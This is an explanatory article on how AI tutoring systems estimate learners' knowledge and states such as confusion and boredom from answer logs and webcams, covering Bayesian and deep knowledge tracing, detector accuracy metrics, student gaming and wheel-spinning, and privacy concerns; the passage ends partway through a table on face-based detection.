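# How AI tutors sense engagement and confusion, what adapting to them achieves, and where it errs or intrudes

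## What does it mean for a tutor to adapt to a learner's state?

An intelligent tutoring system is software that sets tasks, follows a learner's work step by step, and chooses hints, feedback or the next task from a model of the learner. Schools and universities have used such systems to teach algebra, physics, programming and biology. Most of them model what the learner knows, estimating which skills the learner has probably mastered and which need more practice. Some also estimate whether the learner is engaged, confused, bored or frustrated, and change their teaching accordingly. All of these are learner states, which are conditions of a learner at a given moment that bear on teaching. Researchers use "affect" to mean the feelings that accompany learning, including blends of feeling and thought such as confusion.

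### One equation, four steps

Suppose a thirteen-year-old called Ana is solving 3(x − 4) = 18 in an algebra tutor. She types 3x − 4 = 18, and the program marks the line as not equivalent to the one above it. She deletes the line, does nothing for forty seconds, types the same thing again, then opens a hint and closes it two seconds later. In the sensing step, the program records all of this in the interaction log, a time-stamped record of answers, hint requests, pauses and clicks.

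In the next step, inference, the program lowers its estimate of the probability that Ana can multiply out a bracket, say from 0.6 to 0.4. It separately calculates a 0.7 probability that she is confused and a 0.1 probability that she is bored. It then acts on both estimates by asking a question its designers chose for students who are confused but still trying: if three bags are each four sweets short, how many sweets are missing altogether? The designers might have chosen an easier equation for a student who had given up. Ana types 3x − 12 = 18, and soon after x = 10. In the last step, observation, the program reads those two lines, raises its estimate of her skill, lowers its estimate of her confusion, and begins the loop again.

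Ana is invented, but the cycle is standard. In *Adaptive Educational Systems*, Shute and Zapata-Rivera divide it into capturing information about the learner, analysing it, selecting a response and presenting it. A stored "learner model" links the analysis to the selection. Observing the result is the next round of capture. They also describe a shorter version in which the software continuously monitors the learner and updates the learner model but never changes the teaching, which makes it a form of assessment.

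The forty-second pause is weak evidence of Ana's state, because she may have been thinking hard or talking to a neighbour. Her recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis either, because the question about the sweets might have helped a bored student just as much.

### Knowledge, engagement, confusion, boredom, frustration

A learner's knowledge and affect can vary separately. Two students might fail to expand a bracket, one because she has never understood the rule and the other because he stopped paying attention ten minutes ago. A tutor that models only knowledge gives them both the same extra practice. A third student might be bored because she gets everything right.

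In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010) studied states that plausibly belong to learning, rather than the basic emotions psychologists have traditionally studied, such as fear, anger and sadness. They argued that students seldom feel sadness or fear in a tutoring session of half an hour to two hours. They compared three programs: a conversational tutor for computer literacy, a puzzle game, and Aplusix, an algebra tutor that checks each line of working much as Ana's does. Users of the conversational tutor judged their own states from video afterwards, while trained observers coded the states of students using the other two. Four of these states matter most here.

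| State | Meaning | Signs the observers looked for | Average share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | Interest and close focus that come from involvement in the task | Leaning towards the computer, mouthing solutions | 60% |
| Confusion | A noticeable lack of understanding | Scratching the head, returning to the same part of the screen, checking a neighbour's work | 13% |
| Boredom | Weariness or restlessness from lack of interest | Slouching, chin resting on the palm | 4–6% |
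| Frustration | Dissatisfaction or annoyance | Banging the keyboard or mouse, deep sighs | 4–6% |

The averages mostly reflect one setting, because 140 of the 204 students used Aplusix in Philippine high schools. Among the 28 American undergraduates who used the conversational tutor, the most common report was of no distinguishable feeling.

Engagement is the most loosely defined of these terms. Booth, Bosch and D'Mello (2023), in *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning*, use it to cover feelings about a task, visible participation in it, and mental effort, all of which vary with the activity and the time scale. A student can complete every exercise while her mind wanders, or concentrate fully for five minutes in a course she is about to drop. Tutors that adapt from moment to moment try to detect short-term engagement, usually called engaged concentration.

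Confusion and frustration also overlap. Students often feel both at once or one right after the other, and some researchers now speak of "confrustion", a family of related states in which mild frustration may have more in common with confusion than with the frustration that makes people quit.

### Why a tutor has to infer them

No instrument measures boredom directly. According to D'Mello and Jensen in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, emotions arise from the interaction of brain, body and surroundings, so they cannot be found by examining any one of these alone. The same emotion can also look different from case to case. For example, anxiety a day before a speech looks little like anxiety a minute before it. Knowledge cannot be observed directly either, because students sometimes guess the right answer without understanding the material and make mistakes on material they understand.

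So every estimate relies on a proxy, which can mislead. A neutral face, for example, is weak evidence about concentration. Booth and colleagues point out that a missed class may mean illness, and that perfect attendance may mean obedience more than a wish to learn.

Asking people does not settle what state a learner is in either. A learner has access to her own feelings but may misremember them or give the answer that sounds best. An observer avoids those biases but has others, and cannot see what the learner is thinking. Learners' reports and observers' judgements correlate only very weakly, and training observers to agree with one another does not seem to bring their judgements closer to learners' reports. This is a serious problem because the software learns from such human judgements.

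### Why researchers think the states matter

According to D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, feelings influence performance by changing how learners think; few researchers suppose that they raise or lower test scores directly. In the paper's example of anxiety, worrying about failure uses up working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are reasoning about, and leaves less of it for the problem. Moderate negative feeling can narrow attention usefully, but too much produces tunnel vision. A tutor can therefore try to change the feeling, or change the task so that the feeling does less damage.

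Boredom has the clearest link to poor academic results. Booth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 19,052 students in which boredom correlated at −0.24 with academic success, a modest association. Boredom may affect success partly through students' behaviour. Baker and colleagues found that boredom was the most persistent state in all three programs they studied. In Aplusix, it was also the only state that raised the chance of "gaming the system" (exploiting hints or guessing to get through tasks instead of learning) at the next observation. Frustration, which designers had worried about more, had no such effect, and none of the 39 students who became frustrated in Aplusix gamed it next. In the puzzle game, the link between boredom and gaming was not significant overall, although only eight students were ever bored.

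Confusion is harder to classify as good or bad. In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) report that past studies fairly consistently link engaged concentration with better learning and boredom with worse, but conflict on confusion and frustration. Brief confusion that the student resolves tends to accompany learning, and long confusion tends to accompany failure. Two experiments that D'Mello and colleagues describe, with 63 and 76 learners, tried to provoke confusion by having two animated characters contradict each other about a scientific study. The contradictions improved later test scores only among learners whom they had confused. This suggests that confusion may help, but the experimenters could not assign anyone to be confused, and the people who noticed the contradiction may have been more attentive to begin with. Most of this research calls for the same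 caution, since a student who is already struggling has more reason to be bored.

It helps a tutor to know whether a learner's confusion is likely to resolve. D'Mello and Graesser's *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* presents an influential model of how confusion develops. In this model, an engaged learner becomes confused when she meets an obstacle. If she works it out, she returns to engagement, but if she stays stuck, her confusion turns into frustration and eventually boredom. On this account, a well-timed hint helps her before she becomes frustrated.

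Later evidence mostly does not support the model. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues, in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, reanalyzed the data from ten earlier publications and tested each step against chance. Only the first step, from engagement to confusion, occurred more often than chance across the pooled data. The step from confusion to frustration was *less* common than chance. Part of the earlier support came from a statistical error. Researchers had removed the cases where a student stayed in the same state, which with four states raises the chance value of the usual measure from 0 to about 0.11, but they still compared their results with 0. Patterns also differed by country, with four transitions above chance in the American data and none in the Philippine data. The re-analysis relied mostly on classroom observations made at intervals, so it could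 have missed quick changes that laboratory studies caught. Still, a designer cannot assume that a confused student is becoming bored, so the tutor has to keep checking the student's state.

### From modelling knowledge to modelling feeling

The idea of computers coaching students individually dates from around 1970. The LISP Tutor of 1983 was one of the first systems to do this with clear practical success. It taught the programming language LISP by comparing each step of a student's work with the steps a competent programmer might take. Its successors added knowledge tracing, which uses a learner's sequence of answers to estimate the probability that they have mastered a skill. These tutors typically keep setting problems on a skill until that probability reaches 95 per cent.

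According to D'Mello and colleagues, these tutors responded to learners' cognition but not their feelings for roughly the first twenty years. Two things changed that. Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* (1997) prompted a wave of research on machines that detect and respond to emotion. Meanwhile, the gains from modelling knowledge in ever finer detail seemed to be levelling off, and some researchers wondered whether neglecting affect and motivation was part of the reason.

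Prototypes that responded to students' emotions followed in the early 2000s. Cristina Conati built a probabilistic model of joy and distress in players of an educational game, Diane Litman and Scott Silliman's physics tutor detected cues in students' speech, and a group at MIT combined data on facial features, posture and mouse behaviour. AutoTutor, the conversational tutor in the comparison above, later gained a version that responded to boredom, confusion and frustration. Cameras and pressure-sensitive chairs are awkward to install in schools, so researchers also tried to get the same information from interaction logs alone. By the early 2020s, one such project had used data from 69,174 students on an online algebra platform.

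The newest tutors are built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A student can write "I don't get why you flipped the sign" and receive a reply that addresses both the mistake and the tone, without developers having built a separate component to recognise confusion. These tutors do not necessarily judge a student's state more accurately than older systems, and researchers test this with the measures they developed for those systems.

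### Labels, detectors and scores

A detector is a trained model that estimates from data whether a learner is in a given state. To build one, researchers first collect ground-truth labels, the human judgements or self-reports that the detector will learn to reproduce. For example, an observer might watch Ana for twenty seconds and label her "confused". A learning algorithm then finds patterns in the log or video that go with each label, and the researchers test the detector on students whose data was not used in training. Despite the name "ground truth", an observer's label may differ from the learner's own account. If Ana would have called herself frustrated, a detector that outputs "confused" is still scored as correct because it matches the observer's label.

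A score can only be interpreted against the base rate, which is how often a state occurs in the data. If students are bored 5 per cent of the time, a program that always reports "not bored" is right 95 per cent of the time, even though it never detects boredom.

Kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and Bosch and Paquette (2018), in *Metrics for Discrete Student Models*, list it among the common measures for models of student affect and behaviour. The formula is

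κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If an observer labels 10 of 100 moments as confused, detector A, which never reports confusion, agrees with the observer 90 times. Chance agreement for such a detector is also 90 per cent, so its kappa is 0. Detector B reports confusion 10 times and is right 5 times, so it also agrees with the observer 90 times. But its chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which gives a kappa of 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The detectors have the same raw accuracy, but only B identifies any of the confused moments. For comparison, when Baker and colleagues had pairs of trained people code the same Aplusix students at the same moments, the pairs reached a kappa of 0.63.

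AUC, which some papers report in a near-identical form called A′, instead measures how often a detector gives a higher score to a random moment when the student was bored than to a random moment when she was not. Suppose it scores two bored moments at 0.7 and 0.4, and three others at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The bored moment has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In one study that D'Mello and Jensen review, detectors using the logs of a school mathematics tutor had values between 0.63 and 0.68 for boredom, frustration, confusion and engaged concentration. Those values are clearly above chance but leave considerable uncertainty about any one student. Someone must still decide how high a detector's score has to be before the tutor acts, because AUC does not set that threshold.

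### What could go wrong

The tutor's estimate may be wrong. It may mistake Ana's thinking for confusion and interrupt her, or miss her boredom for the rest of the lesson. Booth and colleagues complain that developers have focused almost entirely on matching human labels, and that only a handful of studies connect automated engagement estimates to outcomes such as learning gains.

The other worry is privacy, which would remain a concern even if every estimate were right. To estimate a student's state, software has to watch her closely, and this creates a record of her moods and lapses as well as her answers. She may not know that the record exists or have any say in who sees it. In the "WebcamGate" scandal of 2010, thousands of webcam and desktop images were found to have been taken from students' computers without their knowledge or permission. Efforts to improve validity can add to the privacy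 problem. Booth and colleagues propose combining several sources of evidence about each learner, which means recording more of what she does unless designers are careful.

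## How does a tutor infer a learner's state from answers and clicks?

A tutor has to record a student's answers to mark them, so the interaction log needs no extra equipment. A standard calculation, simple enough to do by hand, turns those answers into an estimate of what the student knows. Estimating affect takes more work and usually begins with human observers in classrooms.

### Estimating knowledge from right and wrong answers

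Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in the mid-1990s. In their model a student either knows a skill or does not. The program keeps a probability that she knows it, and revises that probability after her first answer to each new problem. Four numbers control the revision, and designers estimate them separately for each skill:

- the prior, which is the probability that a student knows the skill before she starts
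- the learning rate, the probability that a student who lacks the skill picks it up at each opportunity to practise
- the guess rate, the probability of a right answer from someone who lacks the skill
- the slip rate, the probability of a wrong answer from someone who has it

Suppose Ana moves on to factorising, where the prior is 0.30, the learning rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the slip rate 0.10. She could get the first problem right by knowing the skill and not slipping, with probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or by guessing correctly without knowing it, with probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. If she answers correctly, the probability that she knows the skill rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.659.

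If she answers wrong, she may know the skill but have slipped (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03), or she may lack the skill and not have guessed the right answer (0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56). The probability that she knows the skill falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or 0.051.

Then comes the learning step. Whatever she answered, she has had another chance to learn, so the program adds a tenth of the remaining doubt. After a right answer the estimate is 0.659 + 0.341 × 0.10 = 0.693, and after a wrong one it is 0.051 + 0.949 × 0.10 = 0.146. With p for the current estimate, g for guess, s for slip and t for the learning rate, the general formulas are:

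after a right answer, P = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer, P = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

after the learning step, new p = P + (1 − P)t

Running the same sums over longer sequences gives these estimates:

| Ana's answers so far | Estimate that she knows the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.693 |
| Right, right | 0.919 |
| Right, right, right | 0.983 |
| Right, right, right, wrong | 0.889 |
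| Wrong, then three right | 0.961 |
| Ten wrong | 0.114 |

In the last row, the estimate for a student who fails every problem settles at about 0.11 instead of falling towards zero, because at that level each wrong answer lowers it by exactly as much as the learning step raises it. However long she struggles, her chance of learning from the next problem stays at one in ten in the model, so a tutor that relies on the model alone will keep setting problems.

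The four numbers come from earlier students' answers. In *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, San Pedro, Baker and colleagues searched a grid of possible values for the best fit to data from ASSISTments, a free web-based tutor for school mathematics whose data much of this research uses. In the basic model, the four numbers are the same for everyone who practises a skill, so a quick learner and a slow one with the same answers get the same estimate.

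A fixed slip rate is a particular weakness, since some errors look much more like carelessness than others. San Pedro and colleagues also labelled past errors by looking at what the student did next. If she got the next two problems right, the error was probably a slip. They then trained a second model to predict these labels from data the tutor has at the time of the error, such as how fast the student answered and how often she had asked for help. Its predictions correlated with the labels at 0.458, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

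### From a probability to a decision

The tutor decides when Ana can stop practising by comparing the estimate with a mastery threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.95, she moves on after three right answers in a row, while at 0.90 she needs only two.

Some systems don't use a model. The older Skill Builder problem sets in ASSISTments let students advance after three consecutive right answers, which is also when Ana would reach her threshold if she made no mistakes. The two rules differ once she makes a mistake. If she answers right, right, wrong, right, right, her estimate reaches 0.977 and she can advance under the model, but the simpler rule requires another problem.

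Raising the threshold means fewer students move on before they are ready, but more repeat what they can already do. The choice between 0.90 and 0.95 depends on how much extra practice a designer will accept to avoid passing a student too early, not on the mathematics.

### What neural networks changed

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues replaced the four parameters with a recurrent neural network, in a method called deep knowledge tracing. The network summarises a student's answers so far, across all skills, as a list of numbers. It learns from data how each new answer should change the list, so nobody has to specify a guess rate or a slip rate. If students who can handle ratios also tend to do well on scale drawings, the network can learn the connection, which the basic Bayesian model cannot because it treats every skill separately. Later designs add a memory table or use attention, a technique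 that weights past answers by their relevance to the next question.

The models also differ in what they estimate: a Bayesian model gives the probability that the student has the skill, while a neural model gives the probability that her next answer will be right. With Ana's parameters, even a student who certainly knows the skill has only a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, so a tutor that waited for a 0.95 chance would never let her stop practising. A Bayesian estimate of 0.95 corresponds to a 0.865 chance of a right answer.

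Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied the same cutoffs to six models on four public datasets. With a cutoff of 0.80 on ASSISTments data, Bayesian knowledge tracing advanced 88.9 per cent of student-skill sequences, while deep knowledge tracing advanced 11.3 per cent. On data from a university database course with few skills and mostly right answers, the neural models advanced everyone. Part of the difference between models may come from poor fit, because the Bayesian model predicted answers barely better than chance on two of the datasets (AUC 0.51). Still, a company that replaced a tutor's model but kept the old cutoff could unintentionally change how long students practise.

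Neural models usually predict better. In the same study, deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.750 on ASSISTments against 0.567 for the Bayesian model, though other researchers have got much better results from the Bayesian model. Progress since 2015 has been slow. *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.748 and 0.801 for fifteen neural models on data from a 2020 competition. The original 2015 design scored 0.766. The most accurate model was right about 73 per cent of the time.

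No model could remove all of that error. Even a program that knew whether Ana had the skill would mispredict 10 per cent of her answers if she had it, because of slips, and 20 per cent if she lacked it, because of lucky guesses. Jiang and colleagues therefore sorted predictions by how uncertain a simple statistical model was about them. When they added a neural network to that model, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points among the most predictable answers and by 8.9 points among the least predictable, which made up about three quarters of the data. The simple model had missed patterns in the harder cases, and an overall score would not show where those patterns were.

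Much of the neural models' advantage comes at the start of practice. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, followed 4,743 students through their first eight problems on each of four skills. On the first problem, deep knowledge tracing had an AUC of 0.635 and the Bayesian model 0.482. This is expected because the Bayesian model gives every student the same prior, so it cannot tell them apart, whereas the network can use their work on other skills. The gap had narrowed by the second problem, when the AUCs were 0.698 and 0.659, and by the eighth they were 0.760 and 0.741. The early gap still matters for Ana because her tutor decides her case after three problems.

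Deep knowledge tracing also scored higher on problems where students type the answer (0.808) than on those where they pick one option (0.695), perhaps because picking makes guessing easier.

The networks may also have won some comparisons because they had more information. Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, points out that performance factors analysis, a standard competing model, uses only the number of times a student has succeeded and failed at the skill in question, while the network uses every answer in order. Saputra gave three models the same 20 previous answers and compared their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (lower is better). A logistic regression that took account of order scored 0.1739, the recurrent network 0.1751 and a regression that used only counts 0.1767. The difference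 between the first two is tiny and comes from one sample of 582 students, but it shows that a network is not always necessary.

Saputra also found that, in a widely used copy of the 2009 ASSISTments records, the answer sequences of 817 of the 4,148 students differed from those in the corrected official release.

General-purpose language models have so far done worse at this narrow task. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared them with small models trained on student data, using 64,000 answers from 1,600 students. The small models predicted 72 to 73 per cent of answers correctly. GPT-4o-mini predicted 58.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5 per cent, the latter no better than a baseline that ignores the individual student. A one-billion-parameter language model improved from 33.5 to 71.0 per cent after training on student records, so the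 general models probably lacked training data on how students behave. Most of the team work for Eedi, a learning platform whose own model ranked first, and they tested only small language models from 2024 and 2025. The largest models of late 2026 might do better, but they would also need to be affordable. Serving 100,000 students for a year costs under $2 with the specialised models and between about $1,200 and $25,000 with the language models tested.

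### Building a detector of boredom or confusion

Building an affect detector requires ground-truth labels. For most detectors based on log data, these labels come from BROMP, an observation protocol that Ryan Baker, Ma. Mercedes Rodrigo and Jaclyn Ocumpaugh developed. A trained observer watches one student at a time for up to 20 seconds, records the student's affective state and behaviour, and moves on to the next. For the first ASSISTments detectors, observers coded 229 students in school computer labs.

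Next, the developers match each of the observer's judgements to the tutor's log. The observer's device and the tutor set their clocks by the same internet time server, so a label such as "confused" lines up with the right 20-second clip of activity.

A 20-second clip might contain only two actions, such as a wrong answer after 3 seconds and a hint request after another 12. Developers turn these into features, which are numbers that a learning algorithm can use. *Towards Better Affect Detectors* (Wang, Heffernan and Heffernan, 2015) used 58 features of each action, covering timing, errors, right answers, hints and the student's history with the skill. It then took the mean, minimum, maximum and sum of each feature across the clip, which made 232 numbers per clip. For response time, the example would give 7.5, 3, 12 and 15 seconds. Several of the features also use data from before the clip,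 because the clip alone contains so little information.

The fourth step is to train a classifier for each state. Wang and colleagues tried decision trees, naive Bayes, several kinds of regression and other standard algorithms, adding features one at a time when they improved kappa. Their detector of engaged concentration used six features, including the number of problems in the clip, the share of correct answers in it and the total number of problems the student had attempted so far. These features are good evidence of steady, successful work, but a bright student who is thinking about something else could produce the same numbers.

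Some states are rare, so developers often resample the training clips to make those states appear more often. This can make the detector's scores too high or too low overall, and San Pedro and colleagues had to rescale theirs to match how often observers had seen each state. A raw score of 0.7 for boredom therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 70 per cent chance that the learner is bored.

Finally, the developers test the detector on students whose data was not used to train it. They divide the students into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. If clips from the same student appeared in both the training and test data, the detector could learn that student's habits and appear more accurate than it is. Even this test does not show that a detector built in one kind of school will work in another.

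Baker and colleagues' 2012 detectors for Cognitive Tutor Algebra were the model for this method. They detected engaged concentration, confusion, frustration and boredom from logs alone, and San Pedro and colleagues describe them as somewhat more accurate than the later ASSISTments detectors. Other log-only models of the time had average kappas ranging from below zero to 0.19 under strict testing. The ASSISTments results follow, with A′ first and kappa second.

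| State or behaviour | San Pedro and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, before their improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 0.678, 0.358 | 0.731, 0.417 |
| Confusion | 0.736, 0.274 | 0.625, 0.146 |
| Boredom | 0.632, 0.229 | 0.662, 0.243 |
| Frustration | no detector | 0.597, 0.151 |
| Off-task behaviour | 0.819, 0.506 | no detector |
| Gaming the system | 0.802, 0.370 | no detector |

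Expert human coders agree with one another at a kappa of about 0.6 or 0.7. The detectors score well below that for every feeling. They come closest for off-task behaviour, because a student who stops working leaves an obvious gap in the log.

Better labels and additional features improved the results only slightly. About a quarter of the records Wang and colleagues used had no skill label, so they labelled 388 problems by hand, which raised average kappa from 0.239 to 0.247. Separately, adding features that compared a student with her class raised it to 0.245, and features for common wrong answers improved it by about 5 per cent.

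The next attempt, Botelho, Baker and Heffernan's *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* (2017), applied deep learning to interaction logs. AUC and kappa gave conflicting measures of how good the resulting detectors were.

Harrison, Wixon and colleagues found the same disagreement in *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment*. They used self-reports instead of observers, asking 85 eighth-grade students about every five minutes how interested, confident, excited or frustrated they felt. One detector of confidence had an AUC of 0.70 but a kappa of only 0.02, because it ranked moments fairly well but its default cutoff was in the wrong place. When the researchers learned a better cutoff from the training data, kappa rose to 0.32.

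Self-reports did not make learners' states easier to predict overall. Interest was the most predictable state, with an AUC of about 0.75. One of the two frustration models scored 0.39, worse than guessing. Only one of the eight models was significantly more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. There were only 129 to 154 reports for each feeling, and prompting learners to report their feelings may have changed them.

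### Gaming and wheel-spinning

Detectors of gaming the system rely on patterns that are easier to describe. One is systematic guessing, where a student tries 1, 2, 3 and 4 within a few seconds until the program accepts one. Another is hint abuse, where a student clicks through the hints without reading them to reach the last one, which gives the answer.

Some detectors are sets of hand-written rules, and others learn from examples that people have labelled. In one labelling method, text replay, coders read a short stretch of the log as a list of timed actions. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to clips of eight actions from a chemistry tutor. Its two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.86, well above the usual figure for affect, and found gaming in 39 of 117 clips.

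Good agreement about the pattern does not show what the student is thinking. The ten students in this study thought aloud as they worked, so Zhang and colleagues could compare their clicks with what they said. During gaming, students often spoke at greater length than at other times. They were more likely to be taking in information or noticing errors, and less likely to be planning. This looks more like reacting to one error after another than like disengaging. Ten paid volunteers, nine of them undergraduates, are weak evidence about schoolchildren, and having to talk may have kept them thinking. Still, a tutor that treats every burst of guesses as laziness will sometimes scold a student who is trying.

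Rules also rely on arbitrary cutoffs. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020), a study of a logic tutor, counted a hint request as too quick if it came within 17 seconds. That figure was the lower quartile of the waiting times in the study, so about a quarter of requests had to fall below it however the students behaved. The cutoff works for comparing two groups, and students who received adaptive help made an average of 6 such requests each, against 15 in the control group. The same cutoff is much less reliable for judging a single student's request.

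Gaming also corrupts the estimate of knowledge. A lucky guess on Ana's first factorising problem raises her estimate from 0.30 to 0.693, as much as if she had worked it out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added several kinds of simulated gaming to real tutoring records and tested a Bayesian, a logistic and a neural model. Random guessing tended to do the most damage. Simulating gaming avoids the need to label real gaming by hand, but real students game in messier ways.

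A wheel-spinning student has the opposite problem, because she keeps working but makes no progress. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong, who gave the usual definition, count a student as wheel-spinning if she has not reached mastery within ten attempts. They set mastery at three correct problems. Detectors look for a long run of attempts without progress toward mastery. Because the definition applies only after ten attempts, developers have trained decision trees and recurrent networks to predict the outcome from the first few.

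Ana's knowledge-tracing estimate stops moving at about 0.11 after a string of failures, and a program could take that as a reason to try something else. *Ten Years of Research on Intelligent Educational Games* (2018), on software for spelling and arithmetic, describes a stopping rule that works with any probabilistic model of the student. The rule identified most wheel-spinning students and ended their training on the tasks where they were stuck.

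Under the ten-attempt cutoff, a student who masters the skill on the eleventh problem still counts as wheel-spinning. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) adds that the cutoff judges whole problems, so a tutor can't use it to decide when to help with a single step. The paper also finds it poorly suited to open-ended tasks, where a short, efficient solution matters more than a correct one.

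Telling gaming from wheel-spinning matters because they may call for opposite responses. A student who games takes hints before trying to work without them. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (2020) cites work suggesting that wheel-spinning may be associated with avoiding help, in which case the tutor should offer a hint the student has not asked for. Gaming and wheel-spinning can also occur together.

### Why one signal fits several states

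Ana's forty-second pause over 3(x − 4) = 18 was ambiguous when it happened. What she does next narrows the possibilities, but rarely to one:

| After the pause | One explanation | Another that fits as well |
|---|---|---|
| She enters a correct line | She was concentrating and worked it out | A neighbour told her |
| She enters the same wrong line again | She is confused and has no other idea | She was daydreaming and retyped it without looking |
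| She clicks quickly through all the hints | She has given up and wants the answer | She has read the early hints before and needs the last one |

Even researchers who know a system well can take a signal to mean the opposite of what it does. Harrison and colleagues expected students who changed topic to be frustrated or bored, but found that topic changes were associated with more interest and excitement and less frustration, probably because many students changed topic after finishing one. The log recorded the same event whether a student had finished a topic or was fed up with it.

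Wang and colleagues found that common wrong answers are similarly ambiguous. Such an answer can come from a student who is thinking hard but has a typical misconception, and students who gave common wrong answers were more likely to be concentrating. Some of these answers are also popular guesses, and the boredom detector also used a feature based on common wrong answers.

Combining many features helps, because a pause after five quick successes means something different from a pause after five errors. But the combination is only reliable for the software that produced the data. Zhang and colleagues, in the think-aloud study, cite earlier work in which aspects of the tutor's design, such as abstract hints and poorly designed toolbars, explained up to 56 per cent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as students' own traits did. If designers rewrite the hints, the same clicks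 may no longer indicate the states that observers originally recorded.

### From a mathematics tutor to college

Researchers have also checked detectors against students' later outcomes, using the ASSISTments affect detectors to predict state test scores, college enrolment, and whether students majored in science or engineering.

In the college study, San Pedro and colleagues ran the detectors over about 2.1 million logged actions from 3,747 New England students who had used ASSISTments in middle school, mostly between 2004 and 2007, and averaged the results for each student. Of these students, 2,166 later enrolled in college. On average, those who enrolled had shown more knowledge and engaged concentration than the others, and less boredom, confusion and gaming. Off-task behaviour made no significant difference. A model that combined the strongest predictors had an A′ of 0.686, meaning that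 given one student who enrolled and one who did not, it would rank them correctly about 69% of the time.

That is impressive for a few years of mathematics exercises and suggests the detectors measure something real, but it does not show that they correctly identify when a student is bored. For one thing, the groups differed only slightly in affect. Average estimated boredom was 0.278 among students who went to college and 0.287 among those who did not, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The groups differed much more in knowledge and correct answers.

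The detectors also use errors and hints as inputs, so a "boredom" score could predict college enrolment because weaker students give more wrong answers, whatever they were feeling. The combined model gives some reason to suspect this. On their own, higher boredom and confusion scores went with lower odds of enrolling. Once the model adjusted for knowledge, correctness, carelessness and use of the tutor, both relationships reversed, and each standard deviation of estimated boredom went with 18 per cent *higher* odds. San Pedro and colleagues suggest that, after this adjustment, the boredom score reflects students who found the work too easy, and the confusion score reflects those who had resolved their confusion. Both explanations are plausible, but the students were not asked about them.

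Averaging can also make a poor detector look good. A detector might misjudge 30 per cent of moments, at random. It would then report boredom in about 42 per cent of moments for a student who is bored 30 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), and in about 34 per cent for a student who is bored 10 per cent of the time. Over a thousand moments, it would almost always rank the two students correctly, even though it is often wrong about individual moments and badly overstates how bored both students are.

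A counsellor reviewing a year of records could make some use of those averages. But a tutor deciding whether to interrupt Ana now must judge from the current moment alone, so its detector should be tested on how well it agrees with someone who was watching at the time. The boredom detector in the college study agreed with observers at a kappa of 0.229.

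## What do cameras, eye trackers and body sensors add?

The interaction log did not show why Ana paused for forty seconds, but a webcam could at least have shown which way she was facing. Researchers have tried webcams, eye trackers, microphones, pressure-sensitive chairs, wristbands and electrodes. They build detectors from the sensor data in much the same way as from logs.

### Faces in a school computer lab

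Face-reading software usually starts with action units, a standard set of codes for facial muscle movements such as lowering the brow. The program finds the face in each frame of video, estimates how likely each action unit is to be present, and records the position and angle of the head. These numbers don't measure feelings. Ana might lower her brow because she is confused, concentrating, or squinting in the sun.

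Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues tested the method under ordinary school conditions in *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild* (2015). At a public school in the southeastern United States, 137 eighth- and ninth-graders played Physics Playground, a game in which they draw ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards to get a ball to a balloon. About 20 students played at a time, each in front of a $30 webcam. The students fidgeted, chatted and crowded round one another's screens. Over two days, BROMP observers recorded 1,767 judgements of the students' affect.

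The researchers calculated the maximum, median and standard deviation of every facial measure over the few seconds of video before each judgement, which gave 78 features. Three more features measured body movement by the share of pixels that changed between frames. They trained 14 kinds of classifier on about two thirds of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 150 random splits of the students.

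In a follow-up, *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, Bosch, Chen and colleagues added features from the game's log, such as the time spent on a level and the number of objects drawn. The table gives AUCs from both studies. The last three columns come from the follow-up and cover only moments with usable data from both face and log.

| State or behaviour | Share of observations | Face, first study | Face | Log | Face and log |
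|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delight | 2.3% | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.662 | 0.865 |
| Off-task behaviour | 4.9% | 0.816 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Engaged concentration | 77.6% | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Confusion | 2.3% | 0.649 | 0.573 | 0.600 | 0.596 |
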